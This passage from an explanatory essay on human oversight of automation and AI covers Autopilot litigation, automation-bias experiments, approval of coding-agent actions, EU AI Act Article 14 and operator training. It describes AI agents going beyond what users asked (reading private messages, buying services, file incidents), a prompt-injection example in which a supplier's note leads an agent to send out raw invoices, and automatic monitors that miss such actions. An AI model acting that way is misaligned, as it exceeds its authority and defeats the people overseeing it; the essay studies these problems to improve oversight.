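The case against Tesla was about what it had allowed McGee to do. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Tesla told owners to use Autopilot only on divided highways without cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The car used the force of the driver's hands on the wheel as a measure of attention. If a driver ignored its warnings, it disabled Autopilot, but only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had been locked out 23 times in the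 three months he had owned the car, including once on the trip that ended in the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, but Tesla called that opinion speculative.

Tesla had also given drivers mixed messages about their role. A 2016 company video showed a car driving itself and stated that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", which, taken literally, means that the person's only function is to be responsible. It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

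Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla reads the cap as counting only its own share of the compensation, which would limit the punitive damages to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in early December 2026.

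The Florida verdict is compatible with the outcome in Tempe, because a criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty, while a civil jury can divide the fault. One verdict also doesn't establish a trend. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found that Tesla bore no blame. But the Florida jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, who was obviously negligent, and still held Tesla partly responsible.

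Whatever the appeal court decides, the case shows designers that an instruction to pay attention doesn't make the driver a reliable fallback. If a car has locked a driver out 23 times, those lockouts are good evidence that the driver often isn't ready to take over. The designer has to decide how the car should respond to that evidence, and a lockout that ends when the driver shifts into park and back is a very weak response.

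### Does liability keep operators attentive?

The usual defence of holding operators liable is that people take more care when they must answer for the result. Drivers may watch the road less if they expect the manufacturer to pay. Tesla and its supporters put more weight on manufacturers' incentives. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that a company which adds one safety feature should not have to pay because it left out others, and that such verdicts will discourage new safety technology. Tesla similarly argues that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many more people. These are serious arguments about how much manufacturers should pay, but they are not evidence that liability improves operators' monitoring.

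Some experimental evidence suggests that accountability helps. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried something similar with airline pilots in 1998, but imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Participants also expected to answer to a researcher soon, which is quite different from facing a small chance of a lawsuit or prosecution years later.

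Both crashes show that a remote threat does little to keep operators attentive. Uber's operators knew they could lose their jobs for using a phone, and Arizona law prohibited watching video while driving, but at least 18 operators broke the rule. McGee risked his own life as well as a lawsuit. Airline pilots usually die in the crash they fail to prevent, so the law can hardly give them a much stronger reason to pay attention.

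Liability may still discourage deliberate choices, such as starting a television show before a shift, if operators think somebody will find out. An operator who expected a supervisor to check the camera footage that evening would have had more reason to put the phone away than one who knew only that a court might someday ask for it.

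## Human approval of AI decisions and actions

Many people now supervise AI systems instead of plants or vehicles. A doctor considers an AI's analysis of a scan before making a diagnosis, and a programmer decides whether an AI agent may delete a file. (An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps.) Designers expect these reviewers to notice when the system is wrong, know enough to correct it, and take responsibility for the result, much as they did with control-room operators.

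Programmers who approve an agent's actions rarely have to react within seconds, as pilots sometimes do, because an agent that asks for permission waits for the answer. The drawback is that the agent does nothing in the meantime.

Other problems get worse. The work is entirely mental, and mental skills seem to fade fastest without practice. Errors can look just like good work. A made-up legal precedent looks like a real one, whereas a reactor at 50 °C is obviously too hot. Often no alarm sounds, because nothing has detected the mistake. The machine may also produce more than anyone can read. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

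Mica Endsley, who ran the 1995 route-planning experiment with Kiris, drew up a list of such difficulties in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). Her five ironies were roughly these:

1. AI is still not very intelligent.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less people understand it.
3. The more capable it is, the less well people adapt their own behaviour to make up for its failings.
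4. The more intelligent it is, the harder it is to see its limits and biases, and so to know when to use it.
5. The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it.

The first quickly became outdated, now that programmers leave agents to work alone for hours. The other four don't depend on AI being weak, and later experiments have tested parts of them.

### Reviewing an AI's advice

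Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, made an AI less accurate while doctors and final-year medical students were using it. The 48 participants, 18 of them students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

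Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others had to answer first and could then change their minds. Requiring people to answer first is called cognitive forcing, and it should make them think for themselves before the AI can influence them.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last three blocks the participants did better than the AI but worse than doctors working alone, as estimated from the first answers of the group that answered before seeing the AI's. Answering first did not help, since in the last block that group got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Many of those who answered first must have given up a correct first answer.

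The doctors' unassisted accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but their confidence in it dropped sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors questioned their own judgement when they should have questioned the AI. Afterwards only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

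Missing the first decline is understandable, because a change from one error in ten cases to four is hard to detect without knowing the right answers. In the last block, though, a doctor who was usually right would have disagreed with the AI most of the time. The artificial task could have affected the results in either direction, since participants had no patient in front of them and no other test results, but also no waiting room full of people. A real AI is unlikely to be wrong every time, and a subtler fault would probably be harder to notice.

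Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

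Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and disregard AI advice that is correct. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI identified every severe case. Without it, the cardiologists misdiagnosed severe narrowing 20.6% of the time, and with it they did only slightly better. Most of their errors involved a less obvious form of the disease, and these errors persisted even when the AI pointed to the correct diagnosis. The AI did make their reports faster and more consistent. If a hospital responded to the radiologists' results by telling its doctors to trust AI less, they could disregard correct advice more often.

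### When a person and an AI do better together

Whether a reviewer improves on the AI depends on how many of its errors they correct and how many of its right answers they spoil. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, the reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers, and the reviewer wrongly overturns a share s of its right ones. Then:

joint accuracy = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

Review improves accuracy only if c / s is greater than a / (1 − a). If the AI is right 60% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. The ratio to exceed rises to 9 when the AI is right 90% of the time, and to 99 at 99%. As the AI improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same goes from raising accuracy to lowering it.

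This happened in the heart-sound study. When the AI was 90% reliable, participants were right 81% of the time, so they made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. When the AI was always wrong, they corrected 58% of its errors.

People and AI together can still outperform either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Results were better for creating content than for making decisions. They also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one study of classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In a study of spotting fake hotel reviews, the same figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. One plausible explanation is that people who are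 good at a task can also tell when to ignore advice about it.

The reviewer and the AI also have to make different mistakes, since a reviewer who misses every error the AI makes can't correct any. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this result synergy and treats it as the most demanding of three standards for human oversight. The other two are taking over when the AI fails and detecting its errors. Synergy isn't always the right goal, because accuracy counts every error equally. A reviewer who wrongly changes ten trivial answers but stops one fatal overdose is still worth having, even though average accuracy falls.

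### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents commonly ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. The request works like an alarm that sounds whether or not anything is wrong. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of these requests, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later company post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

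Neither figure proves that users are careless. If one request in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all requests. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that users can read critically when the decision seems worth the effort, though they reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

A test that uses commands known to be dangerous provides better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown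 after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop could be due to differences between testers, if people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose. But the difference was very large, with auto mode blocking 89% of the same commands.

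The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to auto mode. Auto mode stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943. At their usual rate of 13.6%, the testers would have stopped about 16 of those 116. They apparently did worst on the kinds of commands that auto mode also tended to miss, where a second opinion was most needed.

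Auto mode's 89% comes from commands that were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic checkers of three widely used coding agents on actions outside what the user had asked for. The checkers wrongly approved 54% to 93% of these actions, partly because users' requests often don't spell out what the agent may do. An automatic checker therefore can't simply replace a human in judging what the user wanted.

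### What an approval request leaves out

Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Partway through, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong. The danger comes from an earlier step, as it did with the dye-reactor batch that had spent an hour too cold.

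In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or refuse agents' requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with the exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
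| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging it better could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. With each of the fuller displays, people let through 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

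The volunteers also took longer with the better displays. At 33 seconds each, a hundred requests take 55 minutes. These volunteers had an easier job than most reviewers in one respect, because half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Where dangerous requests are rare, reviewers will probably miss a larger share of them, as people did with rare signals in the monitoring experiments.

More information can also mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked agents' work after it was finished. Participants missed errors when they had the usual list of the agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

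People without technical training have similar trouble with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven. They may have allowed some because they liked the idea, since 30 of the 34 people in that group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. They allowed 32% of the other six actions.

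Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, postponing the decision. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. Yan had expected such rules to give people stronger control. Perhaps setting rules made them feel safe, but the experiment can't show this. Yan also didn't assign all of the group's members at random.

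Programmers describe the same habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, about 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading each request defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate their own care in a survey like this. 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which works well against obvious dangers but poorly against those that look routine.

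*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically, a setting users had often turned on to avoid hundreds of requests. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but anyone who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval fails.

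### Overseeing as a job

Most of these experiments last an hour or less. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Each week, besides teaching, the tutors had to read at least five conversations between an AI learning assistant and its 159 students and comment on the assistant's behaviour.

The tutors had a manageable workload and plenty of freedom in how they did the work, but they found it repetitive and compared it to a chore. Not knowing whether their comments changed anything bothered them most. For most of the term the comments changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to establish their quality before using them. The researchers used them once, to revise the assistant's instructions. They also let tutors choose which conversations to read and share interesting ones with each other.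 The tutors liked both changes but remained unsure that their work mattered.

Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, and the study didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors they caught. Still, their complaint adds a lack of feedback to the boredom and responsibility that Bainbridge described in monitoring. A plant operator who opens a valve can learn from seeing the temperature fall, but a person who reviews AI conversations afterwards may never see any result to learn from.

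### Whether overseeing AI weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage goes beyond boredom. Their position paper reviews earlier research and presents no new experiment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reliable oversight takes attention, situation awareness, critical judgement and knowledge of the task.
2. Extended use of AI weakens all of these.
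3. An agent's user is usually also its overseer, so overseeing it means using it for long periods.
4. Therefore "oversight degrades the overseer".
5. Companies train AI systems partly on users' reactions. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could produce agents whose plans are easier to approve and harder to judge.

The review shows that people often accept wrong suggestions from machines, that developers take shortcuts when they check agents' work, and that many users say they struggle to stay engaged. The experiments on approval support these findings.

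The evidence for lasting harm is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they call it initial evidence, and writing with AI is different from supervising an agent. The colonoscopy studies come closer to testing whether skill declines, but their results conflict. None of the paper's evidence comes from testing overseers' judgement before and after months of supervising agents. In Anthropic's experiment, the detection rate fell within single sessions, and a break might restore it, as it did for Mackworth's participants.

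Another problem with the fourth step is that delegation, not oversight, may cause the loss of skill. On Bainbridge's account, people lose skill because they stop doing the work. A programmer who reviewed an agent's code in the morning and wrote their own in the afternoon would probably keep more skill than a colleague who did the same amount of review but wrote no code. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, which makes more sense if lack of practice is the cause.

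The fifth step is a prediction, which the paper presents as a potential loop. The prediction is plausible given the cited research, in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. The paper gives no example of an agent that became harder to oversee in this way.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and because agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. There is some sign of adaptation, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. They seem to be replacing a routine check with a more selective one, but a count of interruptions doesn't show whether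 they interrupt at the right moments.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 puts most of this duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

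The article then lists what the design must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capabilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar

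When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The EU AI Act rightly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, but making people aware of the bias is a weak remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent it, and a company could easily treat an on-screen warning as sufficient.

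Requiring a person's approval isn't enough to ensure oversight. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person whom the system needs to produce a decision from one who can correct a system that otherwise runs by itself. They argue that oversight in the legal sense belongs to the second role and requires a real capacity to intervene. A clerk who has to sign every decision, and does so without reading them, is necessary to the process but doesn't oversee it. One person can hold both roles, and Baum and Laux think designers have to plan for the conflict between them.

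Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. The EU published that regulation on 24 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

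### Green's objection and the case for oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. The policies nevertheless make it acceptable for an agency to use a flawed or controversial algorithm, because a person is supposedly there to catch its mistakes. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and the vendor blame that person when something goes wrong, a position Elish describes as a moral crumple zone. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review.

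The experiments only partly support Green's first claim. The doctors in the heart-sound study corrected more than half of the AI's errors when it was always wrong, and reviewers with good displays refused about three-quarters of unsafe requests. These rates make human review useful, but they are far below what an agency would need if the reviewer were its main protection.

The claim about legitimacy depends on what the agency would have done without an oversight rule. If it would have used the algorithm anyway, even a mediocre reviewer may prevent some harm. If the algorithm was acceptable only because a reviewer was promised, the rule may have exposed people to a system nobody would otherwise have approved. Psychological experiments can't show what an agency would have done, and the answer probably varies by agency.

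Defenders of oversight rules also have good arguments. Gaube and colleagues point out that technical safeguards leave some risks, and that some failures are matters of fairness and justice, which need human judgement. Someone who is wrongly refused a loan needs a person with the authority to reverse the decision. That person can be useful even if they would miss most errors on their own, because the applicant will point this one out. And rules like Article 14 oblige designers to build in ways to stop or override the system, without which no overseer could intervene. But Gaube and colleagues share much of Green's worry. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

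Article 14 partly answers the objection by requiring oversight to be effective, but it doesn't specify how effective. It sets no figure comparable to the ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 allows a driver. A provider might therefore install a stop button, warn users about automation bias and claim to comply without measuring how many errors those users catch. Technical standards could require this measurement. According to the European Parliament (2026), the postponement is meant to ensure the necessary standards are ready before the duties apply.

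## Ways to give operators tasks they can do

If a company measures how many errors its overseers catch and finds that they catch too few, it can try to improve their performance, for instance by giving them more practice, or change the job so that ordinary people can do it. Bainbridge proposed remedies of both kinds. Which remedies can work for a particular fault depends mostly on how much time the operator has to respond to it.

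### Sorting faults by the time available

Bainbridge's advice on take-over comes down to a few questions, which a designer can ask about each fault in this order:

1. Is shutting down simple and cheap? If so, the machine should do it automatically.
2. If not, could the fault do serious harm within seconds? Then only a reliable automatic response is fast enough, and the company should pay for it "whatever the investment needed".
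3. Is there slightly more time? Operators can then steady the process with an overlearned response, one they have practised so often that they hardly need to think about it. This gives them time to look for the cause.
4. Can the process safely wait for several minutes? Then people can work out what is wrong before they act.

Bainbridge thought nobody should build a process if it can develop a fast fault that has no reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The same surely applies to slower faults that neither people nor machines can handle.

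The operator has less time than the interval between the fault and the accident suggests:

time for the operator = time from fault to harm − time until the operator learns of the fault − time the correction takes to work

Suppose the cooling valve at the dye plant sticks, and the batch would run out of control an hour later. The high-temperature alarm sounds after 35 minutes. The operator can open a spare valve, but the batch takes 20 minutes to respond, so the operator has five minutes after the alarm to open it.

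A designer who followed the scheme would not give the operator this job. In a normal batch the acid reacts as fast as it arrives, so an automatic device can prevent most of the heat by stopping the feed, and the company loses a few hours' production. A batch that has been too cold is more dangerous, because acid has built up and will keep reacting after the feed stops. For that case the reactor needs another automatic protection, such as emergency cooling. If the engineers can't make it reliable enough, they should choose a smaller vessel or a different process. The operator can still find out why the valve stuck and whether the batch is worth saving, with plenty of time for both.

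An airliner that loses its airspeed readings while cruising, as Air France 447 did, can't shut down. Its flight controls would have kept it almost level for a while, but the pilots still had to respond. A suitable overlearned response is to set a known nose angle and engine thrust, which keep the aircraft at a safe speed whatever the display shows. The crew can then compare the instruments and open the checklist. On Flight 447, the copilot instead pulled the nose up and used up the time he had to respond.

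Bainbridge wrote that overlearned responses require operators to practise often on a simulator that closely reproduces the real system, and designers to understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. The Air France copilots had not had that practice, and the 737 MAX crews' memory procedure did not allow for the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off. An overlearned response is therefore most useful if it is safe for many different faults, so that operators can use it before they identify the fault. If a fault needs more actions than a person can carry out in time, she wanted the machine to do some of them and a highly practised operator to do the rest.

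By this scheme, Uber should not have relied on the operator of its test car in Tempe to brake in the last second or so. Its engineers had delayed automatic braking because they worried about false alarms, which are a problem for every automatic response. An interlock that often stops the feed when nothing is wrong reduces production, and sooner or later somebody will want to disconnect it.

### Gaining time by making faults visible

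A designer can also give the operator more time by revealing the fault sooner. If the dye plant had an alarm that compared the cooling valve's actual position with the position the controller had commanded, the alarm could sound one minute after the valve stuck. The operator would then have 39 minutes instead of five, enough to diagnose the fault.

The main benefit of automation that fails obviously is that operators can notice the failure. Versions of the Fitts list credited people with "graceful degradation", meaning that their performance declines gradually instead of collapsing. Bainbridge advised against giving computers this quality, because a gradual decline is hard for the operator to notice. The heart-sound experiment supports her, since most participants did not report noticing the AI's gradual decline.

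An abrupt failure isn't always obvious, though. In the 1968 simulator study described earlier, pilots missed far more failures when the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft than when it drifted off course. An aircraft may fly on much as before for some time after the autopilot stops, so pilots also need a clear signal that it has stopped.

When automation fails abruptly, the operator also has to take over the whole job at once. The Air France autopilot disconnected obviously, but the copilots still had no time to prepare. Where possible, the machine should give a clear warning and keep control until the person is ready. UN Regulation 157 normally requires automated cars to do this for a short time. This works only if the machine can detect its own fault, which a language model that invents a legal precedent usually can't do.

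Bainbridge proposed that computers make decisions with methods and at a pace that people can follow. An operator who disagrees with a result could then retrace the steps and find where the disagreement begins. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, displays that showed how an AI agent's action followed from earlier steps helped reviewers refuse unsafe requests, but also slowed them down. A company that bought the system for its speed will be tempted to remove the slow step. It could compromise by slowing the machine only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files or restarting the feed.

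Bainbridge also worried about displays that are very easy to read. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better if they had to think about its meaning. An operator who takes in the state of the plant without effort may therefore learn less about how it works, so the best display for a quick reaction might not be the best for long-term understanding. She presented this as speculation and had no experiment on operators to support it.

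### Practice on the real system

To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. She expected some companies to find this laughable, and said those companies would have to provide simulator practice instead.

Airlines can do something close to what she suggested, and regulators now encourage it. The FAA's alert to airlines, *Manual Flight Operations*, reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. The agency's fuller guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and perhaps entire flights. It also recommends that pilots practise with different combinations of autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust. The captain decides when hand flying is safe, considering the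 weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience. Long flights carry extra pilots who may get little time at the controls, and the FAA wants airlines to make sure they practise too.

The guidance is voluntary, and it advises airlines not to set quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, without scientific evidence for the number. This is sensible, since nobody has established how much practice is enough. But without a minimum, busy pilots can keep leaving the autopilot on.

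*Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, is more cautious. The agency also wants pilots to maintain their manual skills, but thinks airlines should carefully assess the conditions in which pilots practise with passengers on board. It suggests using recorded flight data to check whether hand-flying makes flights less precise. Some European airlines require pilots to use full automation except for take-off and landing, while others encourage them to disconnect the automation whenever possible below a certain altitude. Researchers could learn a lot by giving pilots from both kinds of airline the same simulator test, although the airlines probably also differ in their routes and recruitment.

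Ebbatson's results suggest that recent hand-flying helps, but the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues had much more trouble with navigation than with the controls. A pilot who flies by hand while the computer works out the route gets no practice at navigating. The FAA's definition of manual flight accounts for this by including mental tasks done without the computer or the moving map.

Pilots who follow this guidance will mostly practise in good weather when they have little else to do, but they may have to take over in a storm with several alerts sounding. Manual practice keeps basic skills fresh but doesn't reproduce the conditions of an emergency. At the dye plant, each operator could run part of a batch by hand every month with the feed interlock still on. The night-shift workers in Bainbridge's anecdote were doing an unofficial version of this.

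### Simulators and faults nobody has foreseen

How realistic a simulator has to be depends on the skill being taught. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people could learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one. Operators can use pictures of the control panel to practise recognising faults from steady readings, but if they have to notice how readings change over time, they need a simulation that shows those changes.

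No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. Engineers may also predict a fault without knowing how the system would respond to it. A simulator is based on its builders' assumptions, so it can reproduce their mistakes. A pilot who trained on Boeing's simulated MCAS failure, which left out the accompanying warnings, would have practised an easier emergency than the real one.

Bainbridge concluded that trainers should teach general strategies for solving problems, using rare events that are known to the trainers but not to the trainees. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions "and then put them in the system to provide intelligence".

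The FAA notes that many hand-flown exercises in ordinary pilot training are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It recommends adding unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without a flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

Some experimental evidence supports unpredictable practice. Ten airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulator without knowing what would fail next, while ten others practised the same failures in a predictable order. The first group took longer to identify the failures during practice but coped better in a final test that combined them in a new way. The test took place in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage lasts. Training with puzzling instrument readings did not seem to help the pilots tested by Casner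 and colleagues.

Training may also cost more as the automation improves. Operators who rarely have to intervene don't get the practice that frequent alarms would give them, so they need to get it elsewhere. Bainbridge wrote that perhaps "the final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training. A company estimating its savings from automation should subtract this cost.

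### Inserting test events into real work

Companies have long tried to keep operators attentive by giving them something to do. The classic method is to make them log readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Others suggested making signals more frequent. Bainbridge warned against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

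Many airports avoid this objection by using threat image projection, in which a computer adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Security screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the system immediately shows them whether it was a test. The X-ray machine works normally throughout, so screeners have no reason to distrust it.

The criterion formula given earlier helps explain why this might work. If one bag in 100,000 contained a real bomb and both kinds of error were equally bad, an ideal screener would report a bomb only when the evidence favoured one by 99,999 to 1. If 2.9% of bags also contain a false threat that the screener has to report, the required ratio falls to about 33 to 1. The screener should therefore become much more willing to report something suspicious.

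Experiments support the idea, with limits. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added test displays with a T and told participants afterwards where it was, they found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any more false alarms. In their later experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the test targets resembled the real ones, so a screener who practises on guns may get no better at finding an unusual bomb.

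Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less favourable result. Using simple images that imitated breast scans, they compared two people checking each image with one person who checked half as many but also got a large number of test images, with the same workload. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people given the test images found more of the simulated tumours but also gave more false alarms, and were no better at telling images with tumours from those without. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in a clinic. Their participants were few and were not radiologists, but the formula predicts this pattern. Inserted tests are more attractive at an airport than in a clinic, because a false alarm at an airport usually means opening a bag, while one in a clinic may mean a biopsy.

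Test events also measure performance, which may be their most useful function. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the real items on average, and those who scored better on the test images also caught more of the real items. For a screener with a 79% chance of catching a real item, a test-image score one standard deviation higher would correspond to a chance of about 85%.

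Buser and colleagues found that about 100 test images per screener gave a rough ranking of the screeners, if the images were hard enough. A ranking reliable enough to decide whether somebody needs retraining took several hundred. The average score rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved or because they had seen the images before. The test images were also easier to detect than real threats, so a screener who catches 90% of them will probably miss more than 10% of real threats.

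Some of the images are easy to spot because they look wrong. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The feedback can also mislead screeners. A screener who reports a threat and learns that it was not a test may assume that the bag is safe, when the threat may be real.

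Companies could use the same method to test people who review AI output, by mixing known errors into the real work and making sure that none of them can take effect. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked this way, though each tester saw only one such command. The dye plant should run its tests on a simulator, because an operator who saw a false temperature during a live batch might respond in a way that harmed a healthy reactor.

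### Adaptive automation and shared control

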